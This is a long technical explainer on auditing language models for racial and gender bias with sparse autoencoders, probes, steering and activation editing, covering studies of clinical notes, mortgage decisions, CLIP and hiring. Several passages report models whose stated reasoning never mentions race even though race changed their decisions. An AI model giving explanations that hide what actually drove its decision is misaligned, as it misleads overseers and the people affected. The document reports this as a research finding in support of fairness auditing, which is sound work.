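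$$(3,5,2,1) = 5\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0,\,0) + 1\,(0,1,0,0) + 2\,(0,0,1,0) + (0,0,0,1).$$

The last term is the error. Its squared length is 1, against 39 for the whole representation, so the three latents capture about 97% of the squared length. With JumpReLU's penalty, the loss is $1 + 3\lambda$. A fourth latent pointing along the last coordinate would remove the error and make the loss $4\lambda$, which is lower only if $\lambda$ is below 1. If the last coordinate were the one that differed between Black and White applicants, $\lambda$ above 1 would favour leaving race in the error, where nobody reading the latents would see it.

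Reconstruction errors can make a model's predictions much worse. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations and replaced the original activations at one layer with its reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

Training a good set of autoencoders takes a lot of computing power. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3 to produce Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. An auditor will usually want to use an existing autoencoder, but public ones cover only some open models, and most of Gemma Scope was trained on general text.

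### Matching latents to the attribute

An autoencoder's latents are unlabeled, so to find the ones that track race, the auditor needs documents from people whose race is known. Ahsan and Wallace (2025) applied this procedure to hospital notes in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*

A language model computes a separate representation for each token (a word or part of a word), but race is a property of the patient, so the latents have to be pooled over the document. Ahsan and Wallace took each latent's highest activation in the note. This preserves a latent that fires on a single telling word, but discards how often and where it fires.

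They then predicted race from the pooled latents with a logistic regression that penalises the total size of its weights. With $F_i$ for the pooled activation of latent $i$, the procedure minimises

$$\text{log loss}\Big(\sum_i w_i F_i + b_0,\; a\Big) + \eta \sum_i |w_i| .$$

The penalty sets most of the roughly 16,000 weights to zero, leaving a list short enough to read. The list can omit relevant latents, because if two of them carry much the same information about race, the penalty may keep one and drop the other.

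Gao and colleagues use a simpler match to test whether an autoencoder has found a particular concept. They fit a separate logistic regression to every latent and keep the one with the lowest loss. This takes little compute, but it assumes that a single latent should represent the concept.

Next, the auditor reads the passages where the matching latents fire most strongly. Neuronpedia, a public website, has automatically written descriptions of many latents, but these mostly reflect general text. One Gemma latent described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired in hospital notes on replacements of heart valves and tubes. A latent supposedly about highway development fired on words such as "bypass" and turned out to concern blood flow.

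Ahsan and Wallace therefore generated new descriptions. They gave another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, the ten notes on which a latent fired most strongly and ten on which it did not fire, and asked for an explanation. They scored each explanation by testing whether it distinguished new examples that activate the latent from examples that don't. An auditor of the lender's model would need to do the same with loan applications, because a latent with a harmless general description might respond to the names of segregated neighbourhoods.

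A description can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Under an earlier scoring method, the description that it fires on every "stop" scored well, because covering the latent's activations raised the score more than false alarms lowered it. The auditor should also be cautious about any particular latent, because it may not appear in a second autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026), only 21% of latents reappeared when training started from a different random seed.

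### Race in clinical notes

Ahsan and Wallace studied the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using Gemma Scope autoencoders at a middle layer of each. They used one discharge summary per patient from MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, for adults who reported their race as White or as Black or African-American. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

In both models, the latent with the largest weight fired on references to African-American ethnicity. On its own, this latent predicted a patient's race with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

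If clinicians recorded race equally often for both groups, a detector of explicit mentions could score at most 0.54, according to the formula from the previous section. These scores are higher than that. But the maximum would also be higher if clinicians recorded race mainly for Black patients, so the scores alone don't prove that the latent responds to anything beyond explicit mentions.

The text that the latent fired on is better evidence than its label. The latent fired on "Black" and "African-American", and on conditions more common among Black patients, such as preterm labour and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also fired on cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with the police. An auditor who read only the label, "African-American ethnicity", would have missed these associations. Ahsan and Wallace found a latent with a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an open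 model from OpenAI.

The other latents among the five most predictive of race had descriptions that few readers would connect with race. In the larger model, these descriptions included family relationships and words describing a patient as "interactive".

#### Steering

To test whether the latent affects what the model writes, Ahsan and Wallace raised its activation artificially, a technique known as steering. If $r$ is the race latent and $f_{\max}$ is the highest activation of any latent on the input, they set

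$$f_r' = f_r + \alpha f_{\max}$$

and passed the rebuilt representation to the rest of the model. The model read 500 summaries of hospital stays. For each, it had to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain why.

Steering raised the share of "Yes" answers by 0.51 in the smaller model and 0.80 in the larger. Steering with latents for White patients changed it by −0.01 and 0.09. None of the models' explanations mentioned race, even though the experimenters had changed nothing else about the patient. An auditor who relied on these explanations would have found no sign of the effect.

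The size of the effect depends partly on how Ahsan and Wallace chose $\alpha$. They used 100 separate summaries to look for the value with the best ratio of "Yes" answers to perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text has become, so they were selecting for a strong effect. The comparison with White patients is also uneven, because they used later layers for White patients after finding that the middle-layer candidates also fired on phrases such as "white blood cell". Even so, the large contrast between the two groups shows that the model can connect Blackness with belligerence, though not that it does so on ordinary notes.

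#### Ablation in invented cases

The reverse experiment, called ablation, is to set the latent to zero. Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent short descriptions of patients with a given condition, including their race, and counted how many of the patients in 500 samples were Black.

For a history of cocaine abuse, the smaller model described the patient as Black in 88% of cases. Ablating the latent reduced this to 46%, while instructing the model to avoid stereotypical demographics reduced it to 64%. For high blood pressure in pregnancy, the share fell from 85% to 52% with ablation and to 71% with the instruction. For uterine fibroids, tested in the larger model, it fell from 99% to 73% with ablation and to 84% with the instruction.

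So the latent clearly influences which race the model writes. But this was a favourable test, because Ahsan and Wallace chose conditions on which they already knew the latent fired strongly.

#### Ablation in realistic tasks

In the harder tests, the models had to answer a yes-or-no question about a specific patient. In three tasks, they judged whether a patient was at risk of a condition, given the summary of a hospital stay. In another, Q-Pain, they decided whether to prescribe pain medication in cases where the right answer was always yes. Each case had two versions, one with a Black patient and one with a White patient. The versions differed only in the stated race, except in Q-Pain, where the patient's name could also differ.

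For each version, Ahsan and Wallace subtracted the model's raw score for "No" from its raw score for "Yes". The racial gap is this difference for the Black version minus the difference for the White version. They then ablated every latent whose new description concerned race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger.

| Task | Model | Racial gap before ablation | Change in the yes-minus-no score from ablation |
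|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% |
| Pain medication | 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% |
| Uterine fibroids | 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% |
| Pain medication | 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% |

All five gaps were statistically significant. The largest, 0.51, means that changing the patient's stated race from White to Black multiplied the odds of "Yes" by about 1.7. On pain medication, the smaller model favoured Black patients and the larger one favoured White patients.

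The last column shows how little ablation changed the answers. Ablation also barely changed the racial gap, which that column doesn't measure. It reduced the gap by 0.05 for fibroids and 0.03 for high blood pressure in pregnancy, and had no effect on the gap in the other three tasks. Ablating latents in five consecutive layers worked no better. Instructing the model not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the gap in four of the five tasks, though on cocaine abuse it overcorrected and pushed the model toward "Yes" for White patients.

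### Why the race latents had so little effect

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a simple task may rely on a fairly localised representation of race, while in realistic tasks race may be more dispersed and entangled with clinical concepts. If so, removing race would also remove medical information that the model needs. They also point out that an interpretability tool has not served its purpose if the auditor must still work out whether a clinical latent actually represents race.

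This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Every case stated the patient's race outright, and latents for African-American ethnicity should respond to such phrases. The gap must have come at least partly through something that Ahsan and Wallace did not ablate. That could be latents that mix race with medicine, or latents that carry race but have misleading descriptions, since the researchers selected latents by their descriptions. Ranking all the latents by how much each contributes to the gap between the two versions would help separate these explanations.

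Latents often mix concepts, as Mahran and Simbeck (2025) found in *GPT and Prejudice*. They trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and fitted an autoencoder to each of the model's eight layers. To match latents to concepts, they wrote 665 short prompts labelled for eleven themes, including male, female, marriage and wealth. They scored each latent by average precision, which is 1 if the latent ranks every prompt with the theme above every prompt without it.

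The best latent for "male" scored 0.74 and had no notable second theme. In general, latents became less specific with depth. At layer 2, a latent's score for its second-best theme was on average 41% below its score for the best, but in the last two layers the difference was only 22% to 23%. "Female" usually shared a latent with family, marriage or another theme. An auditor looking for a pure gender latent in this model would therefore be more likely to find one for "male" than for "female", and in the early layers than near the output. The model is tiny and Mahran and Simbeck chose the themes themselves, so the pattern may not hold in larger models.

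In the mortgage study discussed earlier, Tripathy and Buckmann searched four layers of their model for latents that differed between applications with Black and White names, after controlling for credit score, income and other financial variables. They found none that seemed related to race, even though adding the average difference between the groups had flipped many decisions.

### Gender in an image model

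The problem of mixed latents is easier to see in an image model. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) worked with CLIP, which matches images to text and can retrieve photographs for a written query. They trained an autoencoder with 16,384 latents on about 37 million images, without gender labels, then tried to remove gender from CLIP's representations of celebrity photographs.

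The main outcome was how much the gender mix of the 500 images that CLIP retrieved for each query differed from the mix in the whole dataset. They measured this by KL divergence, which is 0 when the two mixes are the same. They also checked whether the representations still predicted hair colour, and reported the lowest AUROC among the combinations of gender and hair colour.

They compared three ways of matching latents to gender. The first ranks latents by their weights in a linear probe for gender. The second ranks them by how closely they follow CLIP's own measure of similarity between an image and a phrase such as "a photo of a male". The third, called Stylist, ranks each latent by the distance between the distribution of its values for men and the distribution for women. They kept the top 16 latents from each ranking.

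| Matching method | How gender was removed | KL divergence | Worst-group AUROC for hair colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not removed | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Linear probe | Subtract the matching latents | 0.260 | 0.521 |
| Stylist | Subtract the matching latents | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Stylist | Project out one combined direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |

The usual procedure (second row) made retrieval more skewed, though results varied widely between repetitions. Changing only the matching method (third row) roughly halved the original skew. Both versions reduced the prediction of hair colour almost to chance.

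Bărbălau and colleagues attribute the damage to the lack of a latent for "male" alone. They say the latents instead represent something like "human and male" and "human and female", so subtracting them also removes the model's information about human faces, including hair.

Their own method, in the last row, tries to cancel the shared part. It fits a logistic regression for gender to the 16 latents and uses the resulting weights $w_i$ to combine the latents' encoder directions $E_i$ into a single axis:

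$$v = \sum_{i \in S} w_i E_i .$$

Latents for men get weights of one sign and latents for women the other, so the "human" component largely cancels out. Projecting $v$ out of the representation then removes the difference between the genders while leaving the hair-colour information almost intact. An ordinary concept activation vector, fitted to the same images without the autoencoder, gave a KL divergence of 0.146, which is worse than leaving the representation unchanged. Bărbălau and colleagues think restricting the axis to 16 relevant latents keeps it from picking up spurious correlations.

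No matching method was best everywhere. On FairFace, a more balanced set of faces, the linear probe selected better latents than Stylist did, and subtracting them cut the divergence from 0.130 to 0.057. An auditor who reports the effect of removing "the gender latents" should therefore also report how those latents were chosen, and ideally repeat the test with a different matching method.

An, Jang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter matching rule in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*. They also trained autoencoders without demographic labels, then looked for latents that are active on at least 90% of the images or captions from one group but fall below that threshold for every other group. Among these, they kept the latent with the highest average activation. Turning off the gender latents in CLIP's text encoder cut a measure of gender skew for occupation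 queries from 33.5 to 16.2. Turning off those in the image encoder cut the skew to 21.5 for occupations but did not improve it for queries about activities (19.8 before, 20.0 after). The rule can only find latents that respond to nearly all of a group's images or captions, so it would miss a latent like the one in the clinical notes, which responds to a few words in a minority of documents.

### Starting from labels instead

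An auditor who has race labels might reasonably want a decomposition that uses them. Schröder, Schulz and Hammer excluded unsupervised methods from *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models* (ESANN, April 2025) because such methods are not guaranteed to produce the protected attribute as one of their concepts.

They compared three methods that start from the attribute: concept activation vectors, the concept bottleneck model, and the bias subspace. The concept bottleneck model adds a layer whose units must predict the labelled concepts while the network learns its task. The bias subspace needs no labelled documents. It takes the average embedding $\bar{e}_i$ of a few words that describe group $i$ and subtracts the average over all the groups, $a_i = \bar{e}_i - \mu$.

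The methods that learn from labelled documents did very well on datasets they were trained on but poorly on others. Concept activation vectors detected gender in a dataset of biographies with an F1 score of 0.91 when trained on that dataset, but only 0.45 when trained on others. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect.) Concept bottleneck models dropped from 0.92 to 0.11.

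The two methods transferred worst to tweets labelled as African American or White English, scoring 0.08 and 0.005. They had learned from the training data to detect text that mentions a racial group, but this test required recognising a dialect.

Bias subspaces don't depend on any one dataset and did better on marginalised groups than on majority groups, but their scores correlated slightly less with the true labels overall. Schröder and colleagues concluded that none of the methods gave convincing results without further work.

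Auditors can also combine the two approaches by fitting a concept activation vector to an autoencoder's latents instead of the raw activations. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies this method to automatic graders of spoken English, for attributes including gender, age and first language. The concepts became easier to separate with a linear classifier, but the measured sensitivity of the grades to them weakened, most of all in the small layers where the raw activations had shown the clearest bias. This is a bad tradeoff for an auditor, because it makes an attribute's influence on the output easier to miss.

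## What sparse autoencoders miss

If an auditor scores every latent against race and finds no match, the representation may contain no information about race, or the autoencoder may have failed to capture that information in a recognisable form. In the May 2026 mortgage study described earlier, Tripathy and Buckmann found no race latent, even though the model's representations clearly differed between Black and White names.

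### A race difference without a race latent

The 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications combine 15 typically Black and 15 typically White names with varying credit scores, incomes, loan sizes, loan-to-value ratios and counties. Gemma-3-12B had to answer with one letter, A to approve or B to deny. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, with only the White-named applicant approved in 12 and only the Black-named applicant approved in 10.

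They then recorded the representation at the last token, where the model produces its answer. At each layer, they took the difference between the mean representations of the Black-named and White-named applications.

The length of this vector grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 just before the final layer, where it dropped to about 8. The representations also grew, so the vector was about 1% of the size of a typical representation at both layer 24 and layer 46.

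To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the representations of 32 White-named applicants whom the model had approved. At layers 18 to 24, adding 40 times the vector turned almost all of these approvals into denials. In the early and late layers, steering had little effect. But when they took the vector from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, 10 times the vector was enough to reverse all 32 decisions. The difference in the late layers is therefore not just noise, even though the model no longer responds to it there. (The layer-46 vector is also longer, so a smaller multiple gives a strong push.)

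The search for a race latent used autoencoders at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41, each with about 16,000 latents. Even at layer 24, where steering had worked so well, none of the latents that differed most between Black and White names was recognisably related to race.

### Was the steering too strong?

Adding 40 times a vector that is 1% of the representation's size changes the representation by about 40% of its size. No name produces a change that large in normal use, so the model might deny the loan simply because its computation has broken down. Something similar happened when Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. At the layers that responded to steering, the model assigned less than half of its probability to the two permitted answers combined.

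Their placebo test used pairs of names from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer approvals. This is good evidence of encoding, because changing the name matters more when the race changes too. It is weaker evidence about steering, because multiplying a short vector by forty gives a smaller intervention than multiplying a long one by forty, and they report no placebo vector scaled up to the same length.

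The size of the push alone can't explain the reversals, because subtracting the vector moves a representation just as far, but toward White names, and this had little effect on Gemma's decisions. Qwen2.5-14B showed the opposite asymmetry, with steering most effective on Black-named applications.

### Race in the reconstruction error

Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that race may be spread over many latents, or that 16,000 latents may be too few. Race could also lie in the reconstruction error. A vector 1% as long as the representation accounts for only 0.01% of its squared length, so an autoencoder that rebuilt 99% of the squared length could leave out the race difference entirely with little effect on its training loss.

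*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tests how well a linear function of the original representation predicts an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Noise would be unpredictable, so a good prediction means that the autoencoder missed linear structure that its dictionary could have held. On clinical text, the general-purpose Gemma Scope autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B missed more of this structure than autoencoders trained on clinical text. The clinical autoencoders had smaller errors, and a larger share of what remained was non-linear. Loan applications are also specialised documents, so a general-purpose autoencoder may well miss regularities that matter to a lender. The study doesn't measure how much of the missed structure concerns race.

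An auditor can test whether the autoencoder's reconstruction error encodes race by fitting a race probe to it. If the probe predicts race on held-out applicants, an audit of the latents alone is incomplete. If the probe fails, the full representation may still encode race. Suppose one coordinate of the representation is exactly $r$, which is +1 for Black applicants and −1 for White applicants. If the autoencoder reconstructs that coordinate as random noise $n$, the error is $r - n$. When the noise is large, neither the reconstruction nor the error predicts race well, but their sum is exactly $r$. The auditor therefore needs to probe the full representation as well.

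### Race spread over many latents

An attribute can be easy to recover from the latents together but very hard to detect in any one of them. Suppose 100 latents vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and each averages 0.2 higher for Black applicants. A single latent separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.56, which few auditors would notice. The sum of all 100 has an AUROC of 0.92.

*Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports a distributed pattern for race and ethnicity in language models. The models also differed in what their features emphasised, such as geography, language, culture or historical context, so a list of race-related themes that works for one model may miss the relevant latents in another.

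Age poses a related problem because it varies continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B represents age, temperature, calendar years and similar concepts along curved shapes instead of single directions. They trained five types of autoencoder on one layer and found that rebuilding each shape took far more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. For calendar years, some latents tracked the decade and others tracked the last digit.

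An auditor looking for a latent that means "over 40" might find dozens that each respond to a few ages. Removing one of them could push the representation off the curve that encodes age without removing age. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tend to fire together or exclude each other, which recovered several known concepts, including political bias. They consider this grouping a workaround because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups.

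### Larger dictionaries and plain probes

There is only weak evidence that a larger dictionary would remedy this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on latents with probes on raw activations across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. Dictionary size, which ranged up to a million latents, made relatively little difference. Allowing more latents to be active at once helped more.

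For each task, they selected the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with five standard methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, applied to the raw activations. Then, as a practitioner might, they picked whichever method did best on validation data for each task. They picked the latent probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including it as an option slightly lowered the average test score.

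Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help when data were scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, but found no meaningful improvement in any case. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, latent probes often did worse than plain logistic regression. This matters for a lender whose applicants change over time.

Newer autoencoders have not improved these results much. *Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) introduces a design that clearly beats earlier autoencoders on SAEBench, a standard benchmark, but is only marginally better on the same 113 tasks.

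An auditor should run a plain probe on the model's activations before drawing conclusions from a search through latents. If the probe recovers race and no latent does, the activations encode race but the autoencoder has failed to isolate it in a latent. Latents may still help explain what the probe is detecting, although Kantamneni and colleagues got many of the same insights from simpler methods.

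### The geometry each autoencoder assumes

The activation function limits which concepts a latent can isolate. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives these limits from the region of representation space where a latent is active.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active when a weighted sum of the representation's entries exceeds a threshold. The inputs that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK latent is active only when it is among the $k$ largest, so the region where it is active depends on the other latents. TopK suits concepts that lie at different angles from the origin. Because $k$ is the same for every input, TopK also assumes that all concepts need about the same number of dimensions.

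Hindupur and colleagues tested both assumptions on artificial data. In one two-dimensional test, no straight line could separate some clusters of points from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored a perfect F1 of 1 on a separable cluster but at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. TopK latents did poorly on both. In another test, five clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK captured 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster occupied. If race involves names, language and neighbourhood in many combinations, a TopK autoencoder with a small $k$ could leave much of the information about race in its reconstruction error.

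They also built an autoencoder, SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close a representation is to a learned example. It scored 1 on both the separable and the inseparable cluster, but it tends to split a concept into special cases. Most of this evidence comes from artificial data and small models, and none of it concerns protected attributes. Still, it gives an auditor a reason to try a second type of autoencoder before reporting that no latent matches.

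These limits apply to single latents. In the earlier example with four points, the attribute was present at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and absent at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and a fitted linear probe learned nothing. A ReLU autoencoder with one latent pointing at each of the four points rebuilds every representation perfectly from a single active latent. The latent for $(1, 1)$ fires for half of the people with the attribute and nobody else, so its AUROC is 0.75. A logistic regression on all four latents recovers the attribute exactly. So an autoencoder can reveal an attribute that a linear probe misses if the auditor looks at more than one latent.

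### Different seeds, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the latents depend on the random seed. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in another to maximize the overall similarity between their directions. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

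In an autoencoder with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across runs with different random seeds. A smaller one for Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 latents, shared 42%. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which is another reason not to rely on dictionary size. Some of the unshared latents had clear interpretations, so a single run can miss a concept that another run would find. An auditor can't test for this by comparing the Gemma Scope autoencoders with each other, because DeepMind initialised them all from the same seed.

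Repeating the training can recover a race latent that one run misses, but a few extra runs are unlikely to help if that latent rarely appears. If each run had an independent 30% chance of producing the latent, five runs would all miss it only 17% of the time. But the chances vary greatly from latent to latent. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

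Gerasimov and colleagues' main finding is that individual unstable latents rarely reappeared, but together they spanned much the same region of the representation space in every run. This makes the instability less worrying. Many different pairs of arrows can define the same flat plane, and each run may find a different pair. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 features shared a plane and 80 did not. The 80 reappeared almost every time, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They note that the experiment doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises in the same way.

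An audit needs to test the space that a group of latents spans, because the individual directions may be arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues similarly explain that when a concept lies on a curve, different sets of latents can cover it equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. But both measures average over general text, so a latent that rarely fires could barely affect them and still change the decision on some loan applications. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. Unstable latents might therefore detect rare strings such as names typical of one racial group, although the researchers did not test names.

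Even closely matched latents from different runs may behave differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a latent from an image model and, separately, its match from a second autoencoder. Li counted the two effects as equivalent if they differed by at most half of the first effect. By this measure, 12% to 70% of matched pairs were equivalent, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the dictionary. Two latents can point in the same direction but fire on different parts of an image.

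A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct well even if its latents aren't reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the full version, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched, rising to 29% with 50 million tokens.

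### Latents with misleading labels

A latent's label may not show that the latent responds to the attribute or drives a related bias. In a harmless case, Neuronpedia described the clinical latents for heart-valve surgery as vehicle maintenance. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports a more serious case, in which the five latents that contributed most to a language model's racial and gender bias all detected formal, academic or technical language. An auditor who searched the labels for "race" or "gender" would have missed them, yet removing such latents reduced bias by 6% to 34%.

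Auditors can't fully rely on high scores for automatic descriptions of latents. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some descriptions of the latents still scored well. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result, in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points during training came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An auditor who searches for latents by description should therefore also rank them by how strongly they differ between groups and by how much they affect the decision.

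### When an autoencoder hides influence

Even if auditors find the attribute among the latents, the autoencoder can distort how much that attribute seems to matter. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, from August 2026, compares two automatic graders of spoken business English. One uses the language model BERT to grade a transcript. The other uses Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and also receives the recording.

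The researchers fitted a linear classifier for each concept and compared its direction with the gradient of the score. Their measure of influence is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two. A value of 1 means the concept has no influence, a value below 1 means it raises the score, and a value above 1 means it lowers the score.

At the input to Whisper's scoring layers, the classifier identified gender with a balanced accuracy of 85.0%, where 50% is chance. The influence measure was 1.02, so gender had almost no effect on scores along that direction. In the BERT grader, which receives no audio, accuracy was 57.4% in one layer and 51.8% in the next.

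The 85% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers tested the classifier on the same speakers they used to fit it. With 2,048 numbers per speaker and only 1,256 speakers with a recorded gender, the classifier can fit chance patterns, and a direction that is partly noise will also tend to look unrelated to the score. Still, the model could plausibly encode gender strongly without gender having much influence on the score, since recordings contain obvious cues to gender and human examiners gave men and women the same average score.

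The researchers then repeated the analysis with classifiers fitted to an autoencoder's latents, using the decoder to turn the results back into directions in the original space. This made concepts easier to recover but weakened their measured influence. Several first languages that the original classifiers could not detect became detectable. In the BERT grader's second layer, which has only 20 numbers, the detection figure for Dutch speakers rose from 0.52 to 0.92, but at the input to Whisper's scoring layers it stayed at 0.96.

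A classifier only has to separate the groups, while the influence measure depends on the exact direction. Autoencoders are trained for reconstruction, which gives no special weight to directions that affect the score.

The autoencoder's figure of 0.92 may be more accurate if it separated being Dutch from speaking good English. The original direction may have mixed the two, since Dutch speakers scored 0.82 points higher than the others on average, on a scale from 0 to 6. The results for proficiency itself count against this explanation. In the same BERT layer, the measured influence of having at least basic English (level A2) weakened from 0.46 to 0.67, though that of upper-intermediate English (B2) grew slightly stronger, from 0.76 to 0.68. In Whisper's last hidden layer, the influence of reaching the intermediate level (B1) disappeared, going from 0.88 to 1.01, even though the grader is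 meant to measure proficiency.

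## Testing whether an encoded attribute changes decisions

Probes, factors and latents can show that a lender's model encodes race. To find out whether the model uses race, an auditor has to change the information about race, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes.

### Ways to intervene

The simplest method is to change the input. The auditor submits each application twice, once with a name typical of Black Americans and once with a name typical of White Americans, and compares the decisions. This works without access to the model's internals, but it measures only the effect of the name, not the effect of cues that stay the same in both versions, such as the postcode.

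An auditor with access to the model's internals can instead change an applicant's representation $z$ and run the remaining layers on the result. Let $u$ be a unit vector in a direction that tracks race, so that $z \cdot u$ is the applicant's position along that direction.

- Ablation removes the component along the direction: $z' = z - (z \cdot u)\,u$.
- Interchange replaces one applicant's race component with another's. If $P$ projects onto the direction, or onto a subspace of several directions, then applicant $t$ receives the component of applicant $s$: $z_t' = (I - P)\,z_t + P z_s$.
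- Affine editing moves every applicant to the midpoint between the two groups' averages, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot u - b)\,u, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mu_1 \cdot u + \mu_0 \cdot u).$$

For example, suppose the representation has two numbers, and that White applicants average $(1, 3)$ and Black applicants $(4, 7)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The two averages lie at 3 and 8 along $u$, and the midpoint is $b = 5.5$. An applicant at $(5, 5)$ lies at 7, so the edit gives

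$$(5, 5) - (7 - 5.5)\,(0.6,\, 0.8) = (4.1,\, 3.8),$$

which lies at 5.5.

Ablation would move the same applicant to $(0.8, -0.6)$, at 0 along $u$. That is 3 below the White average and 8 below the Black average, so ablation may give the later layers a representation unlike any they normally receive. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes the same point about language models, where setting a component to zero or to its average changes it by different amounts, and some of these changes take it outside its normal range.

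### Hiring with realistic prompts

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used both paired inputs and affine editing. They gave language models 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed only the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

With a bare prompt, the four open models tested had racial gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Across all models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the passages about diversity from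 Meta's text left gaps of similar size.

GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to write out their reasoning first, and returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An auditor who tested only the second prompt would have missed the gap that appeared with the other two.

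The written reasoning didn't reveal the gaps. Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, changing the name and pronouns changed the decision, but the reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model described a career in military IT as transferable when the candidate was Tamika Williams and as a reason for rejection when the candidate was Todd Baker.

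#### Editing race and gender

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models, because the method requires access to activations. They computed the race and gender directions at each layer by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The activations came from 116 scenarios invented by Tamkin and colleagues, including hiring and credit decisions, in which only the person's demographics varied. They edited the activations at every layer and every token of the prompt.

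The edit reduced the gaps on real résumés to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all cases. This is good evidence that the models had been using something along those directions, but not that the edit removed race. Karvonen and Marks divided each coordinate of the difference by its standard deviation before using it as a direction, which reduced the damage to some models. The resulting direction no longer points exactly along the difference in averages, so the groups' averages can still differ after the edit.

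#### College affiliations

The researchers also tested whether models infer race from less explicit cues. They removed the names from the résumés and added membership in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. Howard is paired with Georgetown because both are in Washington, and Morehouse with Emory because both are in Atlanta.

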